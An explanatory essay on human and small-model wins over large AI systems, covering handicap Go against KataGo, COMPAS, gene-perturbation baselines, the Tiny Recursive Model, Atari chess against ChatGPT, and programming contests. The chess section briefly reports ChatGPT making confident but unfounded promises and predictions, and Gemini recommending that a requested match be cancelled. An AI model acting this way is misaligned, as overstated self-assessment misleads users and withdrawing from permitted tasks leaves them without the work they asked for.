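Some headlines made the result sound like a win on even terms. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* omits the extra stones, as does the International Business Times headline, although that article explains them. PC Gamer's opening sentence also wrongly calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, which Pelrine had already beaten without a handicap. Shin was the first human to win an official series against KataGo under this match's handicap conditions.

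### How much a head start can offset

A player with a large enough head start can beat any opponent, because even perfect play cannot overcome the deficit unless the leader makes mistakes. In Go, both the head start and the mistakes can be roughly measured in points. If Black starts 18.5 points ahead and loses 14 more points through mistakes than White does, Black still wins by 4.5.

That was Shin's margin in the second game. If his starting lead was the same in every game, he gave up about 14 points of it in the second and 7 in the third. He lost the whole lead in the first. These figures probably overstate how much weaker he was, because a player who is ahead may choose a safe move over one worth a few more points. They still fit his view that he would have lost on even terms.

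In chess, versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned through self-play, play humans online starting without a knight, a rook or a queen. These odds are harder to convert into a final margin than extra stones in Go, because a chess game ends only in a win, a loss or a draw. A grandmaster with an extra queen and several hours to think should beat any engine, but with only a few minutes, the same grandmaster is much more likely to make mistakes that let the engine win.

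Shin said that KataGo did not take desperate risks even when it was losing. This is understandable, because KataGo learned by playing copies of itself, and a trap that only a human would fall into gains nothing against them. An engine that aimed for positions where humans make mistakes might need less help to overcome a two-stone handicap. Shin's result measures the gap between him and KataGo as it played in July, not the gap between humans and the best possible Go program.

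Organisers could measure the gap more accurately by varying the head start until the human and the engine each win about half of their games. That head start might be close to two stones for Shin, but it would take many more games to know. This method would be misleading for Pelrine, who could give a version of KataGo nine stones and still win by capturing a ring of its stones.

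## Small models and simple formulas against large neural networks

A better move would have saved the ring of stones that KataGo lost, but in a prediction task there may be no better answer to find. A simple formula can match a large model because the data don't support a better prediction, or because the scoring method doesn't measure what the large model adds. It can also win because the large model is bad at the task. A later model may overcome that weakness, but it can't make up for information missing from the data.

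### Two variables against COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. In one of the best-known comparisons of this kind, a much simpler formula matched it, though COMPAS is not a neural network. For *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online with little or no expertise in criminal justice. Each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants, with facts such as age, sex, current charge and earlier offences, and predicted who would offend again within two years. The sample had 1,000 defendants, so about 20 people judged each one.

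The average participant was right 62% of the time. Pooling the answers for each defendant raised this to 67%, against 65.2% for COMPAS, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Court software no better than mechanical turk at predicting repeat crime*. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that a formula using the same seven facts as the participants reached 66.6%. A formula using only age and the number of previous convictions reached 67%, while COMPAS had 137 variables by Dressel and Farid's count.

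These results amount to a tie, since chance alone moves a percentage from 1,000 cases by about 1.5 points. Surprisingly, 135 more variables did not improve accuracy. Farid's explanation, in GCN (2018), is that COMPAS had reached a limit on accuracy. Suppose 70% of young defendants with many convictions offend again. A formula that predicts a new offence for all of them is right 70% of the time. A more elaborate formula can do better only if another variable separates those who will offend again from those who won't.

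*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error that raised the two-year reoffending rate in the data from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error had little effect on overall accuracy, so it does not explain the tie.

The choice of measure matters more. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, with participants right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. In three other sets of cases, the algorithms did better than the participants. In one of these sets, only 11% of defendants committed a new violent offence. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, while participants were right 83% of the time with feedback after each answer and 60% without it. But predicting that nobody would commit a new violent offence would also have been right 89% of the time.

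For two of those sets, Lin and colleagues had ten more facts about each person, on matters such as employment and drug use. These barely changed the accuracy of their formula, because hardly anyone's estimated risk exceeded 50%, so the best yes-or-no answer was almost always no. The extra facts did improve its ranking of people by risk. Given all the facts about one group, the formula placed in the riskier half 80% of the people who later returned to prison, while untrained people with the same facts placed 58% of them there.

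Extra variables can therefore be useful without raising the percentage of correct answers. This result shows that accuracy was a poor test of whether COMPAS's other variables were useful. It doesn't show that they were, because it comes from a different risk tool.

### Adding up the effects of two genes

Biologists can raise or lower the activity of a gene in living cells and measure how other genes respond. Testing every pair among 19,000 genes would take about 180 million experiments, so they want a computer to predict the results. To do this, several groups have built foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on measurements from millions of cells.

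Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other neural networks with deliberately simple methods. One of these, the additive baseline, predicts the effect of changing two genes, A and B, by adding their separate effects:

prediction = activity with A changed + activity with B changed − activity in untreated cells

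Suppose another gene has an activity of 5.0 in untreated cells, on a logarithmic scale. It rises to 6.0 when researchers boost A and to 5.5 when they boost B. For boosting both, the baseline predicts 6.0 + 5.5 − 5.0 = 6.5. It subtracts 5.0 because adding the two measurements counts the untreated level twice. If the experiment gives 6.4, the prediction is off by 0.1, while a prediction of no change is off by 1.4.

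The data covered 100 single genes and 124 pairs in a line of cancer cells. The neural networks trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The additive baseline used no pairs. Over the 1,000 most active genes, every network had a substantially larger error than the baseline.

Addition works well here because the effects of two genes mostly add up. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found a clear departure from the sum in only 5,035 of 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, or 4%. In the example, a result of 5.8 would be such a departure, because the two changes together did less than the sum of their separate effects.

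The additive baseline always predicts that changing two genes together will have the sum of their separate effects, so it can never predict a departure from that sum. None of the networks was better at finding these departures than a prediction of no change, though a large model should have had an advantage here. The networks rarely predicted that two genes would have a larger effect together than that sum, and when they did, they were usually wrong.

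This looks like a weakness of the models and not just of the scoring. For most genes, three of the foundation models predicted the same activity whichever gene the researchers had changed, so no scoring method could use those predictions to distinguish one experiment from another.

A harder task is to predict the effect of changing a gene that was not changed in any training experiment. There are no separate effects to add, so the simple methods were the average over all training experiments and a linear model. No neural network consistently beat either method. The linear model describes each measured gene with ten numbers and each changed gene with ten more, and connects the two lists through a 10-by-10 table of weights.

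The kind of data mattered more than the size of the model. The only method that consistently beat the others was a linear model that took its description of the changed genes from experiments on a second cell line. Training on measurements of undisturbed cells, as the foundation models had done, gave only a small benefit.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked each model's developers to check their code, which makes a simple operating mistake less likely. They limited the final stage of training to three days, which may have reduced the slowest model's accuracy somewhat. They used only four datasets, all from cancer cells. But other groups got similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), at the drug company Pfizer, reported in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that their simple method beat the leading neural networks.

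### Did the score favour the simple formulas?

Supporters of the large models replied that the benchmarks measured the wrong thing. Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, examined 13 measures on 14 datasets. They argued that common measures, such as average squared error, barely distinguish a good prediction from an uninformative one.

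A hypothetical example shows how predicting no change can score better than a method that finds every gene that responded. In the example, an experiment changes the activity of ten genes by 1.0 each and leaves another 990 unchanged. Predicting no change for any gene gives a total squared error of 10. A second method is off by 0.1 on each of the ten genes and by 0.12 on each of the others, so its total is 10 × 0.01 + 990 × 0.0144, or about 14.4. If only the ten genes count, the second method's error is 0.1, compared with 10 for predicting no change.

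Changes that most experiments have in common also help averages. If almost any disturbance causes the same stress response in cells, the average over all disturbed cells already includes that response. Viñas Torné and colleagues (2025) found in *Systema* that such averages did about as well as three established neural networks on ten datasets.

Miller and colleagues tested the measures with a positive control. Palla explains in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded* that such a control essentially takes real cells from the same experiment and uses them as the prediction, which is about as good as a prediction can be. If the control scores hardly better on a measure than the average over all experiments, that measure can't be used to judge whether a model is any good. The measures that passed either give more weight to the genes that respond most or compare rankings. On these, neural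 networks beat the average and the linear model, but they beat the additive baseline only in some cases.

The reply is right about the average squared error, but it doesn't fully rebut the original result. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had also scored the pairs by correlation and on only the genes that responded most, and the additive baseline still won. In *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, a talk from November 2025, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze object that a score limited to responding genes contains no negative examples. Such a score would leave out the 990 small errors in the invented case, but a biologist who used the predictions to choose the next experiment might waste months on them.

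The winner has repeatedly depended on the choice of measure. *The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026) reports this for predictions of how cells respond to drugs. In *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods on six datasets and varied how many of the most affected genes counted toward the score. On one measure, precision, raising that number from 50 to 4,000 changed the winner in 86.7% of comparisons.

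They traced much of this to a common scoring error. Many models produce one prediction per experiment, and the scoring software copies it to match the number of real cells. A statistical test then treats the copies as independent evidence. They calculated that comparing 100 copies with 100 untreated cells inflates the test statistic more than sevenfold, so tiny predicted effects appear significant.

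When Panagopoulos and colleagues limited the influence of this error, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees, came first overall. It used a public database of what each gene does. The same method came second with gene descriptions from a foundation model. Both finished ahead of the plain linear model and the larger neural networks, although nobody had tuned any method for the test. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* calls the question open, which seems right. Size alone has not been enough to win so far, but the foundation models may have learned something that simpler methods can use.

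### How the Tiny Recursive Model works

In October 2025, the Tiny Recursive Model beat several large language models at a set of puzzles (Jolicoeur-Martineau, *Less is More*, 2025). The network has 7 million parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. DeepSeek R1, one of the models it beat, has about 96,000 times as many.

The puzzles come from ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. Each shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver gets two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People find this fairly easy. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

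A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and a single wrong square makes the grid wrong. The Tiny Recursive Model starts with a complete answer and keeps revising it:

1. It converts the puzzle into numbers, x, and starts with a preset answer, y, and a preset block of working notes, z.
2. It feeds x, y and z into the network, which returns new notes. It does this six times.
3. It feeds y and z into the same network, this time without the puzzle, and gets a new answer.
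4. It runs steps 2 and 3 three times in all, which completes one round.
5. It carries the answer and the notes into the next round, for up to 16 rounds, and then converts the last answer into a grid.

Each round takes 21 passes through the two-layer network, so 16 rounds take 336 passes, and the full calculation is 672 layers deep. Reusing the same parameters keeps their number small but doesn't reduce computation to the same degree.

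During training, the software compares the answer with the correct one after every round, so the network learns to improve whatever answer it receives. This feature contributed most to the performance of an earlier, larger design, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, raising its score from 19% to 39% in an independent analysis that Jolicoeur-Martineau cites.

Her main change was to how the network learns from its errors. The earlier model traced an error back through only the last two passes, while hers traces it through all seven passes of the last cycle. On very hard Sudoku puzzles, this raised the share of correct solutions from 56.5% to 87.4%.

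When the network had four layers instead of two, with about the same amount of computation, its Sudoku score fell to 79.5%. The model had only 1,000 Sudokus to learn from, and Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that the larger network memorised them. The smaller network was probably better suited to so little data.

### A specialist against general models

Jolicoeur-Martineau's results on the public evaluation puzzles include both wins and losses for the small model:

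| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network that answers in one go | 27 million | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| o3-mini (high setting) | unknown | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | unknown | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| Custom system built on Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 79.6% | 29.4% |

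The small model beat some large models of the time, but it never ranked first, because Grok 4 was already well ahead when the paper appeared.

The main objection is that the contest compared a specialist with general-purpose systems. The Tiny Recursive Model trained only on puzzles of this type, with 1,000 variants of each made by swapping colours and by turning, flipping or shifting the grids. The model also learns a separate set of numbers for every puzzle, so it can't attempt a new one until it has trained on that puzzle's example pairs. The rules allow this, because every solver gets the examples. But a language model only needs the examples in its prompt, and it can also answer questions about unrelated subjects such as tax law.

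In the table, a small network without any revision loop scored 21% on ARC-AGI-1, more than DeepSeek R1, so specialised training on the puzzle type was enough to beat that model. Repeated revision probably accounts for much of the remaining rise to 44.6%, and the small model needed it to pass o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The Sudoku result is weaker evidence about large models than it may seem. DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 and o3-mini solved none of the hard Sudokus, but an ordinary search program solves any of them in a fraction of a second. The version of the Tiny Recursive Model that did best at Sudoku solved no mazes, while a version with a different kind of layer solved 85.3% of them.

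*Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026), a follow-up, argues that the earlier Hierarchical Reasoning Model challenged the belief that reasoning requires massive scale. That is fair for fixed-format puzzles that a network can train on. Neither small model has to interpret a question in words or handle a new kind of task.

### Large models overtake it within a year

ARC Prize, which runs the puzzle contests, gave Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper its $50,000 first prize for 2025. The best entry in that year's competition, from a team called NVARC, scored 24% on private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

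The large models then improved quickly. ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026, nine months after the Tiny Recursive Model appeared with 7.8%. In September, OpenAI reported 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra. The small model's score comes from the public puzzles, so the comparison isn't exact, but different puzzles are unlikely to explain a gap of 85 points.

OpenAI may have trained the new models on large numbers of similar puzzles too, but outsiders can't check. If it did, part of their gain comes from the same special practice that helped the small model in 2025.

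Cost is harder to compare. ARC Prize plots cost next to score because it counts efficiency as part of intelligence. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives this explanation for the interactive games that followed the grid puzzles. NVARC's entry cost $0.20 per puzzle, but The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* describes GPT-5.6's cost as negligible, which is too vague for a comparison.

Jolicoeur-Martineau reports computing time instead of a price. Training for ARC-AGI took about three days on four H100s, a type of data-centre processor, or 288 processor-hours. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, that is about $860, or roughly $2 for each of the 400 public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. A new set of puzzles would require more training. Answering adds to the cost because the model solves 1,000 variants of each puzzle and gives the most common answer. At 336 passes through the network per variant,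 one puzzle can take 336,000 passes. A tiny model is easy to store and cheap to train compared with large language models, but it was not clearly cheaper per puzzle than NVARC's entry.

### Finding the ceiling

The best way to tell whether a low score comes from a weak model or from limits in the data is to measure how well anyone can do. At least two people solved every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, so the examples contained enough information, and the language models' scores below 5% in 2025 reflected the models' limits. The gap between people and models then closed quickly.

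For the gene experiments, real cells from the same experiment can serve that purpose. If their measurements predict the result much better than addition does, a better model could improve on the formula. If they predict it hardly any better, measurement noise is the limit, and even a model a thousand times larger will only match the formula. Which case applies can differ between datasets, and even between genes.

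Nobody has measured a comparable limit on how accurately reoffending can be predicted, because a court can't release the same defendant twice to see how often the outcome changes. In 2018, a model with two variables predicted reoffending as accurately as one with 137. This could mean that accuracy can't go much above 67%, or that the other 135 variables were the wrong ones to collect.

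## A 1979 Atari cartridge against ChatGPT, and chatbot chess since

The Tiny Recursive Model had modern hardware and training on exactly the type of puzzle it faced. In June 2025, Video Chess, a far smaller program, beat ChatGPT at chess. Atari released it in 1979 for a home console with a 1.19 MHz processor and 128 bytes of working memory.

### Caruso's experiment

Robert Caruso, an engineer at the software company Citrix, was discussing the history of computer chess with ChatGPT when it proposed a game against Atari's Video Chess. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. Caruso ran Video Chess at beginner level on an emulator, software that imitates the old console, and relayed the moves.

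PC Gamer's *ChatGPT got 'absolutely wrecked' at chess by the 48-year-old Atari VCS* quotes Caruso's account from LinkedIn. For 90 minutes ChatGPT confused rooks with bishops, overlooked pawns that attacked two pieces at once, and lost track of where the pieces were. It blamed the Atari's abstract icons, but played no better after Caruso switched to standard chess notation. It sometimes tried to move pieces that the Atari had already captured. Caruso talked it out of some awful moves and corrected its understanding of the position several times per turn. ChatGPT kept promising to improve if they started over, and eventually conceded. Caruso also wrote that some of its advice was solid when it had the position right.

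In July Caruso tried Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, which also lost. PhoneArena's *You won't believe what the Atari 2600 from 1977 did to ChatGPT* reports that Copilot promised to try hard to remember earlier moves, but that Caruso had to send it a screenshot after every Atari move. By the seventh turn, according to BGR, Copilot had lost two pawns, a knight and a bishop for a single pawn. It then told Caruso to put its own queen where the Atari's queen could take it.

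Google's Gemini never played. It first described itself as similar to a modern chess engine, but after Caruso told it about the two earlier results, it wrote that it would struggle immensely and recommended cancelling the match (Tom's Hardware, *Google Gemini crumbles in the face of Atari Chess challenge*). Neither answer is evidence of how well Gemini would have played.

All of this comes from Caruso's posts and what he told reporters. Futurism notes that there is no video of the ChatGPT contest, and nobody appears to have published the moves or the prompts. heise online's *Google's Gemini no longer wants to play chess* points out that this was one developer's experiment, not a study. The number of games is also unclear, since PC Gamer describes a single 90-minute contest while Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT 'got absolutely wrecked' by Atari 2600 in beginner's chess match* (2025) reports repeated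 losses.

Without a record of the moves, nobody can check whether Caruso relayed every position correctly. He stopped some of ChatGPT's worst moves, which should have helped it, but his corrections may also have filled the conversation with conflicting descriptions of the board.

### How the cartridge keeps the board

nanochess' *Video Chess disassembled and commented* explains the cartridge's code. Half of the console's 128 bytes of memory hold the chessboard, one byte per square. Part of each byte is a code for what is on the square, such as 0 for nothing, 6 for a black pawn and 14 for a white pawn. To evaluate a position, the program counts 3 points for a pawn, 9 for a knight or bishop, 15 for a rook and 27 for a queen.

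To examine a move, the program saves the contents of the two squares involved, makes the move, and goes through the opponent's replies in the same way. Then it restores the squares and tries the next move. It uses alpha-beta pruning and searches further when the position is still changing. PC Gamer wrongly states that the game doesn't think ahead, and Hong wrongly states in *An Atari game from 1979 “wrecked” ChatGPT in chess*, an article for IBM, that it can't prune.

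The program is still very weak on its easy settings. Its maximum search depth is set to 0 at level 8, the easiest, 2 at level 1 and 6 at level 7. Caruso's "beginner level" could mean either of the first two. Atari Compendium's *Video Chess* gives a quick win against level 1, with the program playing Black:

1.e4 e5 2.Qh5 Nc6 3.Nh3 d5 4.Ng5 dxe4 5.Qxf7 checkmate

A person who knows one beginner's trap can beat the Atari program that beat ChatGPT. Walgrey, who plays old games for speed records, did so in four moves on level 8. The program had an exact record of where every piece stood, and probably lost because of the horizon effect. A search of two half-moves finds that the white queen can take a pawn on f7, but ends before showing that Black's king then has no escape.

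### What a chatbot has to work out

Black's fourth move in that game, dxe4, changes two numbers in the Atari's memory. The code for d5 goes from 6 to 0, and the code for e4 goes from 14 to 6. White's pawn is no longer on the stored board, so the program can't try to move it.

A language model has no such table unless someone supplies one, so it has to work out the position from the text of the conversation. "dxe4" means that a black pawn from the d-file captured something on e4. To identify the captured piece as White's pawn, the model has to connect this move with the first move of the game. If it uses the first move but misses the capture, it may suggest 5.exd5, a move by a pawn that is no longer on the board. Caruso reported mistakes of this kind.

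Finding the checkmate takes more work because it depends on facts that follow from the moves but aren't stated directly in the text. The square f7 doesn't appear in any of the first four moves. A black pawn has stood there since the start, the white queen can reach it from h5 because g6 is empty, and the knight on g5 protects the queen after it captures the pawn.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT lost badly to Atari's 1979 Video Chess engine* concludes that ChatGPT lost because it couldn't remember. That is slightly misleading, since the earlier moves were presumably still in the conversation and ChatGPT failed to work out the correct position from them.

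Even a small rate of illegal moves adds up over a game. If 99% of a model's moves are legal and its errors are independent, it will play 40 moves without an illegal one in only 67% of games.

### An older model that did better with move lists

GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023, continues a text instead of holding a conversation. It played passable chess by adding a plausible next move to the record of an unfinished game. *LLMs vs Traditional Chess Engines* (2026), a compilation of other people's results, puts its rating at about 1,800, the level of a good club player. The figure is rough, but it implies far stronger play than anything Caruso described.

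The most likely explanation is that the training text contained many game records in this form. Predicting the next move in a record is easier with some internal representation of the board, so training favors developing one. A conversation full of screenshots, apologies and corrections looks nothing like a game record, so a model may fail to use what it has learned. Later training for conversation may also weaken the skill.

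The prompt can therefore matter as much as the model. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) warns that early reports of surprisingly good chess often relied on a few models and idealised prompts. Those reports are better evidence that a text predictor can learn to follow a game than that it will follow one in ordinary use.

### Was ChatGPT the wrong tool?

The main objection to reading much into the result comes from Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, who told Hong for her article that chess is a search problem, while language models predict the next word. He compared asking ChatGPT to play chess with asking it to be a girlfriend or therapist.

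The objection is right about the comparison, because Video Chess only plays chess and OpenAI did not build ChatGPT to play it. The upset doesn't show that AI is bad at chess, since chess engines had been far stronger than any human for well over a decade.

Hay's explanation is too strong, though, because GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct also predicts the next word and played much better. Nor does it explain why ChatGPT forecast an easy win. Ash Minhas, also of IBM, attributes the forecast to training in which people rate the answers, because people prefer answers that sound helpful and confident.

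Caruso asked whether losing track of the board differs from forgetting other important context in a conversation. If it doesn't, the same fault could affect any long task in which facts keep changing, such as keeping a warehouse inventory. His games can't answer this because chess is unusually unforgiving. Every move changes the position, and one misplaced piece can ruin later decisions.

The web page *Playing chess with GPT* argues that an advanced language model can propose legal, moderately competent moves if it receives the current position every turn, but that nobody should expect it to keep track of the board from memory. If that is right, GPT-4o should have played decently once someone else kept track of the pieces.

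*How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) tested each model on 1,000 puzzles with the position written out. GPT-4o solved 50.1% of them and made an illegal move in 12.7%. The original GPT-4 solved 19.5%.

Kolasani and colleagues had models play full games as Black against an opponent that chose its moves at random. Before each move, the model could request the current board and a list of all legal moves. Even with this help, GPT-4o rarely checkmated its opponent. It won one of its 30 games, drew 27 and lost two, neither because of invalid moves or commands.

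A puzzle has a strong move to find, whereas a game requires steady progress without a hint. GPT-4o seems to have been capable of solving puzzles but very poor at playing games. Copilot's loss is consistent with this, since it received a new picture of the board every turn, though it may have misread the pictures. ChatGPT probably lost both because it lost track of the pieces and because it chose bad moves.

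The choice of model also mattered. OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In the same test, o3 at medium effort won all 30 games, in about 20 moves each. OpenAI had released o3 in April 2025, two months before Caruso's experiment, so a stronger chess player than GPT-4o was already available. GPT-4o was a year old by then, although Tom's Hardware called it OpenAI's newest model.

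### Stronger chatbots, and ratings that disagree

Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, beat ChatGPT in July 2025 without losing a piece. The game is weak evidence of how well ChatGPT plays, because Carlsen beats nearly everyone.

The following month Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, held a knockout tournament for eight language models, which could not use engines. OpenAI's o3 beat Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, 4–0 in the final. According to *LLMs vs Traditional Chess Engines*, Carlsen estimated o3's rating at about 1,200. A Spectator column called the play woeful but noted that most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves. The openings often made sense, as expected of models that have read thousands of opening moves but never seen the positions that arise later.

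Chatbots continued to improve at chess. In September 2025 Saplin wrote in *Can LLMs Play Chess?* that OpenAI's GPT-5 could beat an average player on Chess.com. Two later Google models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, led the chess rankings when Kaggle expanded its contests, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*.

It is harder to say how good the models of 2026 are, because published ratings of the same model disagree enormously:

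| Model | Rating | Source | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (low effort) | 758 | Kolasani and colleagues | Chess.com |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1149 | *ChessBench* | its own |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high effort) | 2201 | Princeton, reported by Novaknown | Lichess |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high effort) | 2071 | Princeton, reported by Novaknown | Lichess |

The two ratings for Gemini 3.1 Pro differ by 1,052 points. If they were on the same scale, the higher-rated version would have an expected score of 99.8% against the lower-rated one. The ratings come from different pools of players, but ratings on different chess websites usually differ by a few hundred points, so the difference in scale is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

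Part of the rest may come from the harness, the software around a model that feeds it inputs, checks its outputs and gives it tools. In tests by Kolasani and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini, at low effort, scored 73.3% against the random player when it had to request the board and the legal moves, and 96.7% when the prompt already contained both. Grok 3 Mini's score fell from 61.7% to 36.7% without the list of legal moves. Removing the list raised o4-mini's score to 86.7%, though with 30 games per setting that rise could be luck.

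The harness also determines what happens after an illegal move. Kolasani and colleagues gave a model three attempts at a valid action before it lost. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of error, a model will fail three times in a row once in a million turns. If the first error counted as a loss, the same model would forfeit a third of its 40-move games. In practice, a model that has misread the position may repeat its mistake, so retries help less than this calculation suggests.

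### Legal moves and good moves

*ChessBench* (2026), a text on results from a benchmark of the same name, argues that language models play chess badly mainly because they make illegal moves. It reports that giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. Anthropic's chatbot Claude wrote the text, so its figures need checking.

The benchmark also gives each model a coherence score, which is the share of its moves that are legal multiplied by the share of its games with no illegal moves. GPT-5.4 had the highest coherence, 0.915, but a rating of 1029. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a coherence of 0.810 and the highest rating, 1149. The most coherent model was therefore not the highest rated, which counts against the text's explanation.

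The experiment with Claude Opus is also ambiguous, because a list of legal moves removes the need both to track the pieces and to work out where they can go. *ChessArena* (2025), another benchmark, comes closer to separating these tasks. Given a position and a square, the model must name the piece there and list all its legal moves. A model that names the piece correctly but lists the wrong moves has located that piece but misapplied the rules. In a separate test, the model must choose the best move.

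A chatbot's failure to notice an impossible position is weaker evidence that it lacks a "model of the board" than it may seem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested several models on a position with a white pawn on g1, where no white pawn can ever stand. Four of them, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, evaluated it as if it were normal, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected it. But the chess engine Stockfish also evaluated it, putting White about five pawns ahead. An engine can rely on other software to check its input.

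Nobody appears to have published a rematch between Video Chess and a newer chatbot. If the Princeton ratings are even roughly right, the best models of 2026 should easily beat the cartridge on its beginner level. The higher levels would be a better test but a slow one, since the manual, according to Walgrey, gives an average of ten hours per move for level 7.

### When the model may use an engine

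Hay thought ChatGPT could probably have won if Caruso had let it write code and keep notes. With notes, a model can record the full position after every move instead of reconstructing the board from the whole conversation, though it can still make mistakes when updating them. Code can do all the bookkeeping by storing the board, applying each move and rejecting illegal ones, and it can also search through possible moves.

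A simple chess program with alpha-beta pruning is short enough that Atari fitted one into 4 kilobytes. On a modern computer, such a program would search much deeper than the cartridge does at beginner level. A chatbot that wrote one and played its moves would very likely win. The win would be good evidence that the chatbot can program and can judge when to use a tool, but almost no evidence about whether the model itself can follow a game. If the chatbot got its moves from Stockfish instead, the match would compare Stockfish with the Atari program.

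Researchers at Princeton built part of a chess engine into a language model called Queen, which they released in October 2026. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) describes the system, which combines the neural network of a Leela Chess Zero engine with a small language model of 3 billion parameters. A connecting network lets the language model use the engine's internal representation of the position while it writes a move and an explanation. Queen does not search through possible moves during play.

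The researchers rate Queen at 2697, above every chatbot they tested. Without the engine's network, the language model rates 514 and lost all 32 of its games. The engine's network alone rates 2987, so adding the language model lowered the rating by about 290 points. Novaknown objects to the paper's claim that Queen surpasses much larger models, because those models had no engine inside them.

These ratings are less precise than they look. Queen's rating comes from only 32 games, four against each of eight engine opponents, so its margin of error is roughly 120 points either way, and more if the opponents were badly matched. That margin is still far smaller than the 2,183-point gap between Queen with the engine's network and Queen without it.

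Queen contained the engine's network but still needed training to become strong. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over seven rounds of training on its own analyses, and much of that gain probably came from learning to use what the network already contained. A chatbot that calls an engine as an outside tool doesn't need to learn this, because it only has to copy the engine's move.

Even without an engine, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided a serious mistake on its first move in 81.9% of 1,000 tactical puzzles, compared with 91.6% for Queen. When the test required a whole sequence of moves without a mistake, the scores fell to 65.1% for Sol and 68.8% for Queen. A longer sequence gives any player more chances to go wrong, and the model must also keep track of the position after moves that exist only in its own text. Even with an engine's view of the starting position, Queen had nearly as much trouble as Sol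 with the later moves.

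## Human leads in programming and puzzle contests, 2025–2026

A chatbot that loses at chess to an old cartridge may still be able to write a program that beats the cartridge. Programming contests test this ability to write programs, and people lost their lead in them between 2025 and 2026. The clearest record comes from the World Tour Finals, which the Japanese contest site AtCoder holds in Tokyo every year. For 2026, AtCoder invited 12 people to each of two divisions based on their 2025 results. OpenAI, which had entered one division in July 2025 and lost to a Polish programmer, won both divisions in July 2026.

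### Approximate and exact problems

In the algorithmic division, contestants must find a method that is both exact and fast. Suppose the task is to count the pairs of numbers that add up to 100 in a list of a million. Checking every pair takes about 500 billion steps. A program that goes through the list once, keeping a tally of the numbers it has already seen, needs only about a million look-ups. Both programs are correct, but only the second finishes within a few seconds.

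In the heuristic division, finding a perfect answer would take far too long, so contestants write a program that produces the best answer it can in the time allowed. They can keep improving the program until the contest ends.

Heuristic problems probably suited AI systems earlier because they reward trial and error. A system can change its program, run it on test data, and keep the change if the score rises. An algorithmic problem may give no sign of progress until the solver has the right idea. OpenAI's models were not good enough to compete in the algorithmic division in 2025, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

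### Dębiak's win in July 2025

The 2025 heuristic final had one problem, AtCoder's *Group Commands and Wall Planning*. A grid of 30 by 30 cells contains 10 to 100 robots, each with its own destination. Before the first move, the program may add walls and divide the robots into groups. Each command then moves one robot, or all the robots in one group, one cell in a chosen direction. A robot stays where it is if a wall or another robot is in the way. The aim is to get every robot to its destination with as few commands as possible.

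The walls are useful because they let the same command move robots different distances. Suppose one robot has to move five cells to the right, and another, in a different row, has to move three. Moving them separately takes eight commands. If they are in the same group and a wall stands just beyond the second robot's destination, five group commands are enough, because the second robot stops at the wall while the first continues. With 100 robots, there are far too many combinations of walls and groups to try.

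On each test, a program's penalty was the number of commands it used plus 100 for every cell by which a robot missed its destination. Any program with the lowest penalty got a billion points, and the others got proportionally less. If the lowest penalty was 450, a program with a penalty of 500 got 900 million. The final ranking used 2,000 tests, so the maximum was 2 trillion points.

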